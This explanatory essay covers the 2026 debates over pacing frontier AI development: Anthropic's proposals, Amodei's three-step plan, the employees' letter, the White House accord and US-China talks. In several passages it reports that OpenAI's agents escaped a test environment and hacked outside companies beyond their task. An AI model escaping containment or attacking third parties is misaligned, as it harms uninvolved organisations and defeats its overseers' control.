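The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, thought this was backwards. He suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research while everyone else got access to it, which he reasoned would stop the frontier from advancing. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite and threatening to sabotage others who tried to use its model for such research. Howard was testing whether Anthropic meant what it said, and did not want a slowdown himself.

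His rule would not have stopped frontier progress. A rival could have used the model to build a better one and become the new leader, and the ban would then have applied to that company instead. The lead would have changed hands more often. But he was right that withholding a model from customers does little to slow research and can lengthen the leader's lead.

### What Anthropic and the government did in June

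On June 4 Anthropic published its conditions for a pause by labs in several countries. *What's Happening Now* reports that the company promised to bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society groups in the following months to work on this. No other major lab responded immediately, although Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier said he was open to a pause that applied to everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

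Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic as asking for the world "to have the option" to stop, but not for anyone to stop yet. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described the statement as a call on the major labs to slow down or pause, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before the statement.

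President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, but it did not prevent Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 one week later. After the signing, officials drew up a framework for reviewing the most advanced systems, which gives the government priority access to them. Companies take part voluntarily, and the terms are confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the terms. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever delayed a model.

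### The employees' letter

People inside the companies issued the next call, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, on July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by Willison's later count. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it.

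The letter's signatories asked Washington to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, so people who disagreed about whether that time had come could easily sign the letter. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

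Within weeks Pachocki was more urgent. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards. He expected labs to slow down before there was any agreement, which differs from the usual company position.

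### Amodei's three steps

In January, Dario Amodei still thought that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that had nothing to do with their task. Neither reason resolved his January objection, but he had come to think that going at full speed was more dangerous than he had believed.

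Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to that of employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the government supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and OpenAI made the same promise.

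In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to what they can verify.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step alone does not slow anything. An evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast, but the company still decides how to respond. Puel called Anthropic's unilateral measures modest. *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to pause training stronger models under certain conditions.

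### Who agreed

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei within hours, although Altman is his main competitor and Musk has sued OpenAI. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, opposed a coordinated slowdown. The table lists their positions, as Huamani reported them, alongside the business interests Huxiu saw behind some of them.

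| Executive | Position in September 2026 | Business interest, according to Huxiu |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the growth of capabilities in three steps | A reputation for safety before selling shares to the public |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should be rapid but slower than it could be | A reason to delay selling shares while losses are heavy |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right"; rivals should test one another's models | xAI is behind and gains if the leaders slow down |
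| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body, probably with industry funding, should test models | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should set its own pace | – |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The market is enough, and no new laws are needed | Nvidia sells the chips |

These motives are plausible, but they do not predict which side each person took. Meta and xAI were almost level on Epoch AI's summer list, both well behind the leaders, yet Musk supported a slowdown and Zuckerberg opposed it. A proposal can also be sound even if the person making it would profit from it.

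Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful objection. He is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf does not think the industry should set its own rules. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but likewise did not want a handful of companies to control it.

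Huang was the most direct opponent of a slowdown. He told a San Francisco conference on September 15 to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The day before, Trump had phoned him during a panel in Los Angeles, and Huang had put the call on speaker for the audience. According to Huxiu, Trump called the recent talk of runaway AI a hoax and said China would be happiest if the United States slowed down. Huang assured him that they would not let that happen.

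### Why the companies wanted the government's help

A company can slow down alone, but it is legally much riskier for several companies to agree to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on agreements to limit output. If three AI companies privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could sue them as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

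A law would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit on how fast they develop AI are not conspiring. American courts also allow competitors to lobby together for one. A government could bind companies that don't want to slow down, such as Meta, and could negotiate with China. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements in September, though it said it would work with other labs with or without the government.

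It is less clear that the companies need an exemption from competition law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether slowing down together needs special protection. The answer probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Competitors set standards together all the time, and a shared test for dangerous abilities looks like an ordinary case of that, but a shared release date looks much more like a cartel.

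*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but it proposes a way to organize safety talks between companies in the meantime. The Daily Wire had made a related charge, that an earlier Anthropic policy paper used real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would cement the company's dominance.

A speed limit could protect the leader or help followers catch up, depending on how lawmakers write it. If every company could improve its models by only a fixed amount each year, the leader would stay ahead, and the critics would be right. If the law set a maximum capability that companies could exceed only after passing certain tests, it would hold back the leaders first, and followers could catch up until they reached the limit too. Amodei's phrase about the rate of progress could mean either kind of limit.

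David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies in reply that they were free to slow down by themselves. He was right about the law, since nothing in competition law prevented Anthropic from setting its own maximum speed and publishing it. His answer is weak as a way of making AI safer, because in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone achieves fairly little and loses nearly all its chance of winning. Still, it is a fair test of how much the companies were willing to give up.

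### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name Trump prefers for AI. The signers for the companies were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

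- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

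The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's approval of these meetings could help if the companies later want to discuss the pace of development, but it does not change competition law.

The accord sets no limits on speed, compute or model capability, and no condition under which anyone has to stop. That is presumably why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it. It also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

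Some of the signers saw the accord as a first step, while the White House thought little more was needed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a large set of products meant to let AI work for longer and more independently. While Altman was still on stage, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its agents began hacking other companies. If those executives ignored their own staff, the accord's outside auditors and board committee might have helped, but only if someone could have made the company heed their warnings.

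### Washington, its allies and Beijing

Amodei's second step relied on democracies working together, but the American government was already organizing other countries around a declaration that favors growth over strict regulation of AI. Nearly three dozen of them signed it in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that wants its allies to regulate lightly is unlikely to ask them a few months later to limit the pace of AI development.

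The third step made a little more progress. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but their governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these were. China said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

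None of this concerns how fast companies develop AI. A channel for incidents could still matter, because it would let each government tell the other that an attack came from runaway software and was not deliberate. The two governments are at least talking, which the American and Soviet governments hardly did about the bomb in the ten months after Hiroshima.

Chinese critics say a slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead. Amodei's essay gives them some grounds, since he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In May Anthropic had argued that democracies must stay ahead of China, and it wants tighter chip controls and an end to distillation. A Chinese official who read both documents could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants China to slow down more than the United States. The Soviet government had a similar complaint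 about the Baruch Plan, which would have required it to stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

American opponents fear the reverse. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that China would benefit. The two complaints are about different arrangements. The United States would keep its lead if both countries slowed equally, but China would catch up if only the United States slowed. A plan that starts with the American companies and adds China later could therefore look unfair to both governments at different times.

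### Whether the United States could slow down alone

*America First* argues that the United States could set the pace by itself, without negotiations, because no other country can produce a frontier model. The essay doubts that China would overtake the United States without American models to learn from. People who think a slowdown needs a global agreement may give up before trying, because such agreements are hard to reach.

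Amodei does not accept this. He is willing to act first on evaluators, and he thinks American companies could slow by as much as their lead over China. He thinks any further slowdown would require China to act too, in a way that others could check. This is partly because he does not want an authoritarian government to have the most powerful AI, even for a short time. Someone more worried about accidents than about Chinese power might accept that risk for a longer pause.

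On either view, the United States could slow for a month or two, because its lead is about five months. The positions differ on a pause of a year or more, which is roughly the extra time that Amodei himself thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

### Whether anyone slowed

The best-documented stop of the year was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, after its agents had done damage. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause, according to Axios, and that it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI both paused and resumed without waiting for its rivals to agree, which shows that a leading company can stop alone when it is frightened enough.

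Releases have not visibly slowed since September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose about as fast as it had over the summer, or faster. That pace was well above the average since 2024.

These scores are a poor test of what the companies decided in September. A model released in November was probably well advanced before Amodei published his essay, so if a company cut back its research in September, its next models might not be noticeably late until 2027. Figures from inside the companies are more up to date, but OpenAI's growing use of AI in its research and METR's October assessment of Anthropic do not suggest a slowdown either.

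The clearest signs of delay in the autumn came from Chinese developers such as Z.ai, which had not chosen to slow down. So far, American chip rules and defenses against distillation seem to have slowed trailing developers more than any promise has slowed the leading ones.

Altman could answer that he only said progress should be slower than it otherwise could be. By that standard, a company can speed up and still be pacing itself, if it would have gone faster without the extra safety work. Outsiders cannot check this from release dates. They would need to know when each model was ready, how long the company held it for testing, and how much compute went to capability research in the meantime. Resident evaluators could collect this information, but the public will learn it only if the companies redact less than Anthropic did from METR's assessment.
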